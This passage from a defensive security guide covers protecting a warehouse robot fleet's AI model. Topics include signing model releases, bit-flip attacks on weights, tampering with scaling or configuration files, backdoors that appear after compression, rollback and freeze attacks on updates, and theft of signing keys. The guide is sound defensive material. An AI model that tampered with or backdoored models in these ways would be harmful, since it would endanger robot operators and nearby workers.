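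Neither method protects the weights once they are in memory. An attacker who gains root while the robot is running can overwrite them there, and the stored file will still match its hash. But the change lasts only until the robot next loads the model, which is better than a robot keeping a replaced file indefinitely. The warehouse operator can restart every robot daily, so that an attacker would have to return through the same flaw each day to keep the change in place.

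Some attackers may be able to change memory without root access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory locations so rapidly that bits in neighbouring locations change. A few changes can be enough to ruin a neural network if the attacker picks the right bits. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by changing 13 of its 93 million bits, whereas changing 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point. They calculated which bits to change and did not have to make the changes through Rowhammer.

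In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) changed bits in model weights on an NVIDIA workstation graphics card. Changing a single bit cut one image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. In the 16-bit number format they attacked, changing the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a small weight by 65,536, making it far larger than the other numbers in the calculation.

Those experiments made classifiers useless, which on a robot would probably look like a breakdown. Changing a few bits to make a VLA pursue an attacker's goal would be much harder. The attacker also has to run a program on the same graphics processor, which a warehouse robot shouldn't allow. Error-correcting memory fixes single changed bits as they occur, with some loss of speed and capacity. A maker choosing a robot's computer should check whether its memory has error correction and whether it is switched on.

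## Signing the model and everything that changes its behaviour

A robot that checks its model file at start-up needs a signed, approved hash to compare the file with. Even weights inside a signed firmware image need their own signature, because the robot maker signs the firmware only after several other parties have handled the model.

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robots starts with another company's base model, trains it further on its own recordings and pays a contractor to compress it. If someone swaps the file on a server between two of these steps, the maker will sign the swapped file along with the rest of the firmware, and all 50 robots will accept it. If each party signs the file it hands over, the next can check that it received the right one. Signing the model separately from the firmware also lets the maker approve each month's weights without rebuilding the firmware.

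### How model signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, applies the signed manifest familiar from firmware to a whole model release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its main parts. The signer's software lists every file's name and hash in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, along with the information needed to check it. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and every hash.

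Because the signature is in a separate file, the method works with any model format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature for the whole set of files. If each file is signed separately, a recipient could end up with genuine files that don't belong together.

CoSAI advises checking a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it. The first check can add almost no time. Kliukovkin (2026) measured this on a cloud server in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a study of how data centres load models. Hashing a 14 GB or 140 GB model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 7% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. A robot's installer should therefore hash the 6 GB as it arrives, if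 its processor can keep up with the download.

### An example manifest

The weights only partly determine what the warehouse robot does. The table lists what its manifest should cover. All the sizes except that of the weights are invented.

| Part of the release | Size | What it does | What could happen if someone changed only this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 GB | Determine the network's output | The robot moves differently in the same scene |
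| Configuration | 5 kB | Describes the network's shape, its camera inputs and how many actions it outputs at once | The network receives the left camera's image as the right one |
| Tokenizer | 10 MB | Turns the words of an instruction into numbers | The network receives a different instruction |
| Action-scaling statistics | 10 kB | Convert the network's output into physical distances | Every movement has the wrong size |
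| Adapter | 50 MB | Adjusts the model to this warehouse | The robot acquires new behaviour, possibly a backdoor |
| Runtime | 500 MB | Loads the other files and runs the network | The program alters or ignores the network's output |

With one entry per part, the manifest would be about a kilobyte. The runtime may already be in the signed system partition, but the manifest should still record which version the maker tested with these weights.

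The action-scaling statistics are easy to overlook. A VLA commonly outputs numbers between −1 and 1, which the robot converts into distances using the range of movements in the training data. Suppose the range for the hand's forward movement is −5 cm to 5 cm per step. If the network outputs u, the robot calculates

movement = low + (u + 1)/2 × (high − low)

With u = 0.4, the hand moves −5 + 0.7 × 10 = 2 cm. If an attacker changes the range to −10 cm to 10 cm, the same output gives −10 + 0.7 × 20 = 4 cm. Every forward or backward movement is now twice as long, although the attacker has edited only two numbers in a 10 kB file. The weights and their hash are unchanged. A limit on the arm's speed would catch only the largest movements. The model might correct some of the error when the next camera image shows the hand in the wrong place, but by then the hand could already have hit something.

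The same fault can happen by accident if the maker ships this month's weights with last month's statistics. A robot that checks both against one manifest would reject the mismatched pair.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested fifteen language and vision-language models, none of which controlled a robot. They could change what the user received without touching the weights, by altering a model's settings file and its wrapper, the script that prepares inputs and processes outputs. They write that users routinely verify weights and programs but protect these text files only weakly.

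A signature over the whole release reveals any change made after signing. It wouldn't stop the attacker described by Arif and colleagues from signing the altered release and publishing it, so the recipient has to check that the signature comes from the expected signer.

Checking tools may also let the user exclude files. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models, *Signature verification*, exclude files used by the version-control system Git. That seems reasonable, but a robot maker that excluded a settings folder would leave the scaling statistics unprotected.

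### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

OMS lets a maker choose how to sign. Traditionally, the maker keeps one private key for years and puts the matching public key in every robot. The alternative is Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The certificate soon expires, so the signer has no permanent key to store. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection.

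With Sigstore, the robot checks that the certificate names the identity it expects. It also uses the log entry to confirm that the signer signed the release while the certificate was valid, so a release can pass verification months after the certificate has expired.

| | Long-lived key | Short-lived certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer has to protect | The private key | The login account and the computers that use it |
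| What the robot has to store | The maker's public key | The expected identity and the public keys of the certificate and log services |
| Can the robot check a release offline? | Yes | It should be able to, if the signature file includes proof of the log entry |
| What the robot can't find out offline | Whether the maker has withdrawn the key | Whether the maker has stopped trusting that identity, or the services have changed their keys |

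Sources differ on whether a Sigstore signature can be checked offline. Kliukovkin writes that the check requires access to Sigstore's public services, and recommends keys or ordinary certificates for isolated sites. But the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, OpenSSF's signing tool, describes a file that contains both the signature and the material needed to check the signature. A robot that already has the services' public keys should be able to check the certificate and log entry without a connection. If those keys have changed since the robot was last online, though, it may reject a genuine release.

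The warehouse robot maker could use both methods. At its own premises, with an internet connection, it could check the Sigstore signature on the supplier's base model. It could then sign the finished release with its own long-lived key, and the robots would need only the matching public key to verify it. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for signing models, partly because the public log makes it harder to give different users different versions. This is a good reason to use Sigstore between companies, but a robot in a warehouse with poor Wi-Fi needs the simplest check that works offline.

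### Who signs models today

Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, a download site, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A robot maker that gets an NVIDIA model from another site should check whether that copy comes with a signature. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental.

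Google has tried making signing automatic on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload using the uploader's identity, so publishers don't have to learn a new tool. The signature shows which account uploaded the model, so anyone who wants a particular company's model still has to know which account is the company's.

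Recipients check signatures much less consistently. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the checksums of downloaded files, but the user has to check the signature with a separate tool. Kliukovkin found in 2026 that publishers were signing models but recipients still had to check them manually on download. He has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used system for running models in data centres, but KServe's developers were still reviewing the design.

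Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, the software that many data centres use to manage their programs. The add-on automatically verifies a model's signature before the program using it starts. A robot maker could build a similar check into its own loader, since the signing tools are open source.

None of these accounts describes a robot that rejects an unsigned model. Robot makers may have built such checks without publishing them, so a buyer has to ask the maker.

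### Compression, compilation and fine-tuning

Robots often run a different file from the one the model's developer signed. Quantization, which here means storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, would shrink the warehouse model from 6 GB to about 1.5 GB, plus some scale factors. Compiling the model rearranges it to run faster on a particular chip. Fine-tuning on site changes the weights or adds an adapter. All of these produce new bytes that don't match the original signature, even when the change is legitimate. CoSAI therefore tells whoever alters a model to sign the result.

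The new signature shows who converted the model, but not that the converted file came from the approved original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file as easily as a faithful conversion. To check the conversion, somebody has to repeat it from the original and compare the hashes.

They examined whether outsiders could do this for popular language models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained a suitable file. For up to 148 of these, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data, the measurements used in choosing which weights to store most accurately. But none of the 198 recorded enough about the conversion software and the computer it ran on to meet the researchers' standard for repeating the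 work.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections with unusually good documentation. Using only the published description, they matched one file exactly. They matched seven after adding two missing details, the number format for each part of the network and a compiler setting. The setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Tiny rounding differences can change how the converter scales a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it stores.

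The researchers also recalculated one model's calibration data from the same text with the same software version, but none of the 186 entries exactly matched the published ones. When they used the recalculated data, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers came out differently. A maker therefore has to keep the calibration file itself and record its hash, because a description of how the file was made isn't enough to reproduce it.

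These differences can hide tampering. If two honest conversions can produce different files, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai used statistical tests to try to distinguish rounding differences from deliberate changes. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could make about 2 million small, randomly placed changes without exceeding the differences Liu and Tsai had to allow for. They also made targeted changes to the numbers representing a single word. In two of three trials these changed the model's next word, and none of the statistical tests detected them.

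An exact comparison would catch all of these changes. With one compiler setting, the two types of computer tested produced identical files for all four compressed formats in the main experiment. There was no measurable loss of quality in the one format checked for it. But the experiments covered only one conversion program running on ordinary processors, so a robot maker would have to test whether its own compiler produces the same file twice.

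For the warehouse fleet, the maker should do the conversion once, on a computer it controls, and sign the result. Its record of the conversion should include:

- the hashes of the original model and the converted file
- the name, version and settings of the conversion program, including how the maker compiled it
- the type of processor it ran on
- the number format used for each part of the network
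- the hash of any calibration file

A second computer can then repeat the conversion from this record before the maker signs anything. Letting each robot compile its own copy is riskier, because the 50 robots might produce slightly different files and the operator would have no single approved hash to check them against.

Fine-tuning on site is harder to control. If every robot learned from its own work, the operator could soon have 50 different models, each needing its own tests and signature. Training one shared adapter instead leaves only one small file to test and sign. The adapter's approval should include the hash of the base weights it was trained with, because it may have unpredictable effects on a later version of those weights.

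### Provenance records and bills of materials

A conversion record is a form of provenance, which is information about where a file came from and how it was made. Software developers already have standard formats for this. In-toto is a format for signed statements about files, and OMS uses it for its manifests. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines that includes a more detailed record of how a file was built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what that record contains, including the identity of the build system, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the files it started from.

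A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For an AI model, the list could include the base model, training datasets and software libraries. OpenSSF's account of the Kaggle experiment mentions plans to generate such lists.

| Record | Example for the warehouse model | What it shows if properly signed | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | The hashes of every file in this month's release | The signer approved these exact files | How anyone made them |
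| SLSA provenance | The training system made these weights from this base model and these recordings | The system's operator vouches for this account | Whether the base model and recordings were clean |
| AI bill of materials | The base model, datasets and libraries | The signer vouches for the list | Whether the list is complete |
| Test record | The release completed 970 of 1,000 picks | The tester vouches for this result | What the robot does in other situations |

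Each record is a claim by its signer. Under CoSAI's approach, the recipient decides whose claims to trust, and trusts a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This is sensible for training, because a second training run usually gives different weights and so can't exactly confirm the first. A provenance record for training is therefore only as reliable as the system that wrote it, and an attacker who controls that system can make it sign a false account.

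Standard records may also omit details that matter for models. According to Liu and Tsai, SLSA has fields that could hold the calibration data and compiler settings, but they are optional. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that SLSA doesn't record which download site a file passed through after it was built. This matters less for a robot that checks the maker's signature, because an altered file fails the check whichever site it came from.

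Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the IETF that two common formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origins without cryptographic proof. The robot maker can partly fix this by including the bill in its signed manifest, so that nobody can alter the bill unnoticed.

The bigger problem is that the information often doesn't exist. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named a base model, and 7.1% named training datasets. Some models were trained from scratch and have no base model to name, but all of them had training data. A robot maker that builds on a model without this information can't supply it later.

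An incomplete bill of materials can still save time after someone discovers a problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a public base model, the warehouse robot's maker could search its records for every release built on that model. Without the records, it would have to ask each team what it had used, and some team members might have left.

### The difference between approved and safe

A valid signature shows that a particular signer approved particular bytes. If someone poisoned the model before the maker signed it, the signature will still verify.

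Signing a model earlier leaves less time for someone to tamper with it unnoticed. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, after training, optimisation and packaging, so the signature doesn't reveal changes made during those stages. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the weights weren't supposed to change in between, a difference in their hashes would reveal tampering by an insider. But an early signature doesn't help if the training data or the base model was already poisoned.

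Repeating a conversion doesn't help either, because a faithful conversion of a poisoned model is also poisoned. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research on models designed to show hidden behaviour only after someone compresses them. They tried and failed to reproduce one such attack on a small language model, so it may be difficult in practice. Even so, the warehouse maker should run its safety tests on the compressed model that the robots will use, with the same adapter, scaling statistics and runtime. Tests on the original 16-bit model could miss a fault that compression introduces, intended or not.

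The maker can then sign the test results together with the manifest's hash, so nobody can present them as results for a different release. The signature proves which files the maker says it tested, but the tests may still have missed a rare trigger.

A signature stays valid even if the maker later discovers a fault in the release. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage could then offer the faulty version again, and it would pass the signature check.

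## Delivering updates so that old or mismatched versions are refused

A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a package is current, meant for this robot or compatible with the software already installed. An attacker without a signing key can therefore do harm using genuine, unmodified packages.

### Attacks that use genuine packages

Suppose release 11 of the warehouse model sometimes failed to detect a person crouching behind a pallet, and the maker fixed this in release 12. The robots now run release 14. In a rollback attack, someone who controls the Wi-Fi sends release 11 again. Its signature is still valid, so a robot that checks only the signature reinstalls release 11 with its old flaw.

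A freeze attack keeps the fix from arriving. While the robots were still on release 11, an attacker could have answered each update request with the maker's old signed statement that release 11 was the newest. The robots would have reported that they were up to date.

Suppose release 15 measures hand positions from the robot's chest instead of from the floor, and the maker ships a new arm controller to match. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker lets the new model through but blocks the new controller. The arm then reaches to the wrong height, even though both programs are genuine.

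An attacker could also send a warehouse robot the package meant for a taller robot from the same maker. The taller robot's network has the same shape but controls longer arms. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz explain in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* that the signature check passes because the signer is authorized to update both types of device.

All four can also happen by accident. A technician can cause a rollback by installing last year's update from a USB stick, and a dropped connection can leave an update half installed.

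Comparing version numbers stops the simplest rollback, but a robot that has missed several updates can still be given an outdated release. A robot that returns from six months of repair with release 8 would accept release 11 as newer, even if release 11 is also out of date. Moran and colleagues suggest giving updates an expiry date, which the robot can show to a person for confirmation. If that person might be the attacker, the robot can check the date against a trusted time server instead.

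### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for securing software downloads begun in 2009, divides signing among four roles. Each role signs its own list with its own key or keys, and every list has a version number and an expiry date. The table shows how the warehouse maker might set this up, with invented expiry periods.

| Role | What it signs | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that robots should trust for each role | 1 year |
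| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file, such as the 6 GB of weights in release 15 | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | 6 weeks |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | 3 days |

A robot looking for updates checks for new root keys, then downloads the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in that order. If an attacker sends the targets list from release 11, the robot rejects it because its version doesn't match the snapshot. If the attacker also sends the old snapshot, that doesn't match the timestamp. If they send the old timestamp too, its version number is lower than the one the robot has stored, so the robot reports a possible rollback. The robot back from repair has only old version numbers stored, but it will still reject the timestamp from release 11 because that timestamp expired months ago.

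Because the timestamp is short-lived, an attacker attempting a freeze attack can repeat the last genuine answer for at most three days before the robot reports a possible freeze. TUF can't make the update arrive, and it lets the robot maker decide how the robot should respond. The warehouse robot should probably keep working with its installed model and alert the operator, because it can't tell an attack from a broken Wi-Fi access point.

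Expiry dates work only if the robot has the correct date. An attacker who can set its clock back can make it accept an expired list. The robot should at least refuse to set its clock earlier than the latest time it has confirmed.

The snapshot helps against mixed versions because it specifies which lists belong together. But TUF only delivers files, so it can't prevent a robot from installing the new model and then failing to install the new controller. The maker could use the targets list, which can hold extra information about each file, to state that release 15 needs controller 8. The robot's installer would have to enforce this requirement.

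The main burden of running TUF is the constant re-signing. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this by far the most controversial part of the design and describes the threat it addresses as fairly narrow. The threat may be narrow for many programs, but a robot that misses a fix for detecting people could injure somebody. Still, if the warehouse maker's signing server stops on a Friday, all 50 robots could be reporting a possible freeze by Monday, and they would refuse an update from a USB stick that a technician prepared the week before.

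### Uptane and the robot's other computers

A car can contain dozens of computers, and TUF doesn't specify which file belongs on which one. Uptane, an extension of TUF for road vehicles, therefore uses two repositories. The image repository lists all the software the maker has approved for any of its vehicles. The director repository keeps an inventory of every vehicle and signs instructions for each one on demand.

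The director signs all day, so its keys have to be online, while the image repository's keys can stay offline. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced makers to choose between tailoring updates to each vehicle and withstanding a break-in at the repository.

*ASSURED* (2018), a study of updates for embedded devices, describes how a vehicle using Uptane sends the director a signed statement from each computer about its software. In a warehouse robot, these statements would show that the arm controller was still at version 7, so the director could specify controller version 8 along with release 15. The robot's main computer would then accept only files whose entries matched in both repositories' lists.

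Someone who took over the director could not make the main computer accept a file the image repository had never approved, but they could tell it to install a bad combination of approved files or an old release still on the approved list. The maker should therefore remove flawed releases from that list promptly.

Every computer that receives updates this way also checks them itself before installing. The standard allows less powerful computers to check only the director's instructions, so an attacker who held the director's keys and controlled the main computer could install anything on them. A robot maker may have to accept this risk for small motor boards, but a computer that can run a VLA can easily do the full check.

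*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019), a survey, reports that two papers criticized Uptane as open to rollback because the car did not verify enough during installation. The current standard, version 2.1.0, is newer and lists rollback as a threat. A maker should still test the installation step, since rollback protection fails if the installer uses an old file from storage.

A new robot has no stored version numbers to compare with its first download. Uptane's *Best Practices* says makers have to install the lists at the factory so that the robot can recognise the genuine repository and refuse old releases.

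### SUIT manifests for small devices

A motor board or battery controller may have too little memory for several signed lists. The IETF's SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) format puts everything into one signed manifest. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a manifest that holds a short list of commands, such as comparing an identifier, fetching a file, checking its hash and running it. The manifest also has a sequence number, and a device must reject any manifest with a lower number than its current one.

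The manifest names the vendor and a class of devices that can all use the same software, so that packages aren't installed on the wrong robot. The class can depend on software as well as hardware, so the warehouse robot maker can keep release 15 off robots with the old arm controller. Installing controller 8 changes a robot's class. Release 15 is addressed only to the new class, so a robot with controller 7 refuses it.

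A maker can also declare the model and the controller a component set, meaning parts that must change together. A device should then refuse a manifest that doesn't supply both.

SUIT gives less protection than TUF against withheld updates. A manifest can have an expiry date if the device has a trustworthy clock, but SUIT has no regularly renewed statement like TUF's timestamp. A motor board that receives no manifest has no way to detect whether the maker has released an update. In a robot, the main computer could run TUF and pass SUIT manifests to the smaller boards.

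The format was still a draft in June 2026. The version that Moran and colleagues submitted in May 2025 was in the publication queue, waiting for other documents it cites.

### What each design costs and stops

| | TUF | Uptane | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | Refused by version number and expiry date | The same, checked against two repositories | Refused by sequence number |
| Withheld update | Noticed when the timestamp expires | Noticed in the same way | Noticed only if the maker adds something |
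| New model with old controller | The installer has to check | The director chooses a matching set | Class identifiers and component sets |
| Package for another robot | The robot refuses files it didn't ask for | The director assigns a file to each computer | Vendor and class identifiers |
| What the maker has to run | One repository and a service that keeps re-signing | Two repositories and an inventory of every robot | A signing step for each release |

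The warehouse fleet has 50 identical robots with one main computer each, so TUF and a compatibility check in the installer would probably be enough. Uptane is worth the extra work when a robot has many computers from different suppliers, or when customers' robots have different combinations of parts.

A brief search of research papers found no robot that uses TUF or Uptane, and no use of either in ROS 2, the widely used open-source robot middleware. Manufacturers may use them without saying so publicly, so buyers should ask. The Uptane standard mentions autonomous aircraft and internet-connected devices only as possible uses. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018), a checklist for assessing robots, tells assessors to verify the source of firmware updates and to check whether ROS and ROS 2 have the latest security updates installed.

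### One model update from start to finish

The sequence below updates a warehouse robot from release 14 to release 15. It uses TUF's checks and two storage partitions, one holding the model in use and the other kept as a spare.

1. Fetch the signed lists. The robot notes the time and requests the root list, timestamp, snapshot and targets list, with a size limit on each so that an endless reply can't fill its storage. If the server doesn't answer, the robot can't tell a fault from an attack. The fleet server should therefore show when each robot last completed a check.

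2. Check roles and versions. The robot confirms that the right role signed each list, that no version number has gone down and that nothing has expired. It should log these failures separately, because they call for different responses. An expiry error on one robot often means a wrong clock, whereas the same error on all 50 suggests a stopped signing server or a freeze attack. The robot also checks compatibility now, before it spends time on the download.

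3. Download the weights. If the 50 robots share a connection of 20 MB per second, the 300 GB takes a little over four hours. An attacker can stretch this out by sending just enough data to avoid a timeout. The download then seems to be progressing but never finishes, so the robot needs a deadline for the whole file as well as for each reply.

4. Verify the download. The robot hashes the file as it arrives and compares the result with the targets list. A mismatch on one robot is probably a transmission fault. If every robot reports the same wrong hash, somebody has put the wrong file on the server, by mistake or on purpose.

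5. Write to the spare partition. Release 14 stays untouched and in use. A power failure here leaves an incomplete copy, which the robot should mark as unusable until it has finished writing. Moran and colleagues require that a device can resume or repeat an interrupted update.

6. Verify again. The robot reads the file back from storage and hashes it once more. If the download was correct and this copy isn't, either the storage is failing or another program has changed the file.

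7. Switch in a safe state. For the warehouse robot, this could mean parked at its charger with its arms lowered and nothing in its grippers. A robot that switched while carrying a box would have no model to tell it what to do until the new weights had loaded. The model and arm controller should change together, through a single setting. A robot that is never idle may never switch, which shows on the fleet server as release 15 downloaded but release 14 running.

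8. Confirm health. The robot loads the new model on trial, runs it on recorded scenes and makes a few slow movements in a clear space. If it doesn't confirm success within a set time, a watchdog timer restarts it with release 14. A check that is too strict can leave a robot alternating between the two releases, which appears in the log as repeated restarts. An attacker who can make the check fail can also force the robot back to release 14.

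9. Advance the rollback counter. The robot records 15 as the lowest release it will accept from now on. If it did this before step 8 and release 15 then failed, it would refuse both models and have nothing to run. If it never does it, release 14 stays installable forever. This failure causes no symptoms, so an assessor has to offer the robot release 14 and see whether it refuses.

The counter needs better protection than an ordinary file, because an attacker with root access could edit the file. Some makers store the counter in fuses or a protected area of the storage chip. This protection also makes mistakes harder to undo. If somebody signs release 15 as release 150, the robots will refuse release 16 as too old.

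TUF's developers call the deliberate version of this a fast-forward attack. In TUF, a maker can recover by replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys. Robots then discard the inflated numbers for those lists. A counter in fuses can't go down, so the maker's signing tool should reject any release number that skips ahead.

### Returning to a model that worked

Suppose release 15 passes its health check, but three days later the operator notices that the robots drop boxes sealed with shiny tape. The quickest remedy is to go back to release 14, which is still on the spare partition, but the rollback counter now blocks this. Without the counter, an attacker could reinstall release 11.

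This conflict is more severe for models than for most firmware. A faulty program often crashes within minutes, and the watchdog catches it, but a slightly worse model may do days of real work before the problem is noticeable. There are several ways to resolve the conflict.

| Method | How soon the old model can return | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a week before advancing the counter | At once, during that week | An attacker can also bring back release 14 during that week |
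| Re-sign the old model as release 16 | Once the maker has approved and signed it | The robots wait for the maker, and old flaws come back with the model |
| Use a separate counter for serious flaws | At once, if no serious flaw lies in between | Somebody has to judge every release correctly |
| Sign a temporary exception for named robots | Once the maker has signed it | The robots need a trustworthy clock and extra code |

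Re-signing works because the number the robot compares is in the signed list or manifest, not in the weights. The maker writes a new manifest with a higher number and the hash of the old file. If the old weights are still on the spare partition, the robot needs only the new manifest, which is a few kilobytes instead of 6 GB. Release 16 then contains an older model than release 15, which can easily confuse staff, so maintenance records should identify models by hash as well as by number.

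With a separate counter, the maker gives each release a second number that goes up only when the release fixes a flaw nobody should be able to bring back. The maker would raise it for release 12, because release 11 could miss a crouching person. If the number then stayed the same for releases 13 to 15, a robot could move among releases 12 to 15 but never return to 11. For a robot, the maker has to count dangerous behaviour as a serious flaw, even when it has nothing to do with hacking.

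The separate counter suits the warehouse fleet best. If the maker raises the counter and then needs the older weights, it can fall back on re-signing them. Waiting a week is simpler and reasonable for routine releases, but it's a poor choice when the new release fixes a dangerous flaw, because the old release stays available just after attackers have learned about the flaw.

Whichever method the maker uses, the old model has to work with the rest of the robot. Release 14 measures hand positions from the floor, so restoring it with controller 8 still in place would produce the same fault as a mix-and-match attack. The operator also has to restore controller 7, which may have its own rollback counter.

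Sometimes neither release is acceptable, for example if release 15 drops boxes and release 14 has a flaw that could hurt someone. Moran and colleagues allow a device to fall back to an older version after a failure, but note that some systems should stop and wait for a new installation instead. A parked warehouse robot can usually wait, but a humanoid that needs a working controller to stay upright has to reach a stable position first.

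A maker that relies on re-signing must also be able to sign at short notice, even at night, without leaving its key where an attacker could use it.

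## Protecting the signing keys and deciding who holds them

An attacker who can sign as the maker can send a malicious model to all 50 warehouse robots, and they will install it. The maker needs separate defences against theft of the key and against being tricked into signing something harmful.

### Stolen keys and deceived signers

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing company networks. In early 2020, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service planted malware on the company's build server, the computer that turned Orion's source code into the finished program. The malware waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine certificate. About 18,000 customers received it, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller group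 that included nine US federal agencies. The first tampered updates went out in March, and the backdoor became public only in December.

In 2023 an extortion group published files it had taken from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The security firm Binarly found keys in the files for signing the firmware of 57 products, and Intel Boot Guard keys covering 116. Boot Guard is a form of secure boot that relies on a hash in the chip's fuses, so MSI can't withdraw those keys from PCs it has already sold. Anyone with the leaked files can sign start-up firmware for those PCs, but still needs a way to write it to them.

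In February 2025, attackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though moving the money required several people to sign with separate hardware devices. The attackers had broken into a developer's computer at Safe, which made Bybit's wallet software, and altered the web page the signers used. The page showed an ordinary transfer while the devices signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The altered code did this only for Bybit, so Safe's other customers saw nothing wrong.

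| | SolarWinds | MSI | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attackers need to steal a key? | No | Yes | No |
| What they controlled | The build server | Copies of the company's files | The page the signers relied on |
| What could get a genuine signature | A program with a backdoor | Any firmware the key's new holder chooses | A transaction that nobody meant to approve |
| Would a new key have fixed it? | No, the server would have used that too | Yes, on devices able to accept one | No |

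A robot maker that discovers a malicious signed release has to find out how the release got its signature before replacing any keys. If the build server is still compromised, the next release will carry the same backdoor and a signature from the new key.

### Offline keys and hardware storage

A maker can limit the damage from key theft by using two levels of keys. The maker keeps the root key in a device that never connects to a network, perhaps in a safe, and takes it out only to authorise other keys, which might happen once a year. The maker signs the monthly models with a release key, which the root key has authorised. If someone steals the release key, the maker uses the root key to authorise a new one and withdraw the old one. The Update Framework's root role works this way. A robot that is switched off or cut off from the network will keep accepting the stolen key until it receives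 notice of the change or the key's authorisation expires.

The release key has to be available at short notice, so it usually belongs in a hardware security module. Because the key never leaves the module, an attacker misusing it can no longer sign once the maker shuts them out. The maker still has to find every signature the attacker obtained, because those remain valid. This is easier if the module keeps its own count of signatures. The warehouse maker expects 12 model releases a year and a few emergency ones, so even one signature without a matching release deserves an investigation.

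### The arithmetic of several signers

A maker can also require more than one person to approve each release. Suppose three people hold one key each, any two of them can approve, and each key has an independent chance p of theft in a given year. An attacker needs at least two keys, and the chance of getting them is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 1%, this is 0.0297% + 0.0001%, or about 0.03%. A single key would have a 1% chance of theft, more than 30 times as high.

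The rule has to account for lost keys as well as stolen ones. The table assumes each key also has an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that the maker can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Requiring all three keys gives the best protection against theft, but the maker would have about a 3% chance each year of being unable to send a safety fix. Requiring two of the three is usually a sensible compromise.

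These figures are correct only if the keys are independent, and the keys often aren't. The three signers may get their files from one build server, or one administrator may manage all three of their computers. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of taking over that shared system and being able to get every signature. The total risk is then 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.03%, or about 0.53%, nearly 18 times the 0.03% for independent keys. Adding signers hardly reduces this total. If signing requires any three of five keys, the chance of enough separate thefts falls to about 0.001%, but the total risk is still about 0.50%.

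Bybit's signers used separate devices but relied on the same web page, so attackers only had to compromise that page. A robot maker's signers should each compute the manifest's hash on a computer that the other signers don't administer, and compare it with the hash shown on the signing device's screen. At least one signer should get the release by a different route from the rest.

The robot's installer can enforce a two-person approval rule by requiring two valid signatures. If a chip's boot ROM checks only one signature, the maker has to enforce the rule at signing, for example with a hardware security module that signs only after two people present their cards. The robot then can't verify that two people approved the release.

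### Reproducible builds and public logs

Comparing separately computed hashes shows signers that they all have the same file, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor that the build server put in it. To detect one, a signer can rebuild the file on another computer and compare the hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that its developers have removed timestamps and other accidental differences so that anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. If one of SolarWinds' signers had been able to rebuild Orion this way on a clean computer, the hashes would have differed, because the attackers had not changed the source code in the company's main repository. Rebuilding would not have revealed a backdoor in the source code itself, or in a compiler that both computers used.

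Signers can't check a model's training by repeating it, since a second run rarely gives the same weights. The maker should therefore restrict access to the training system as tightly as access to the signing key.

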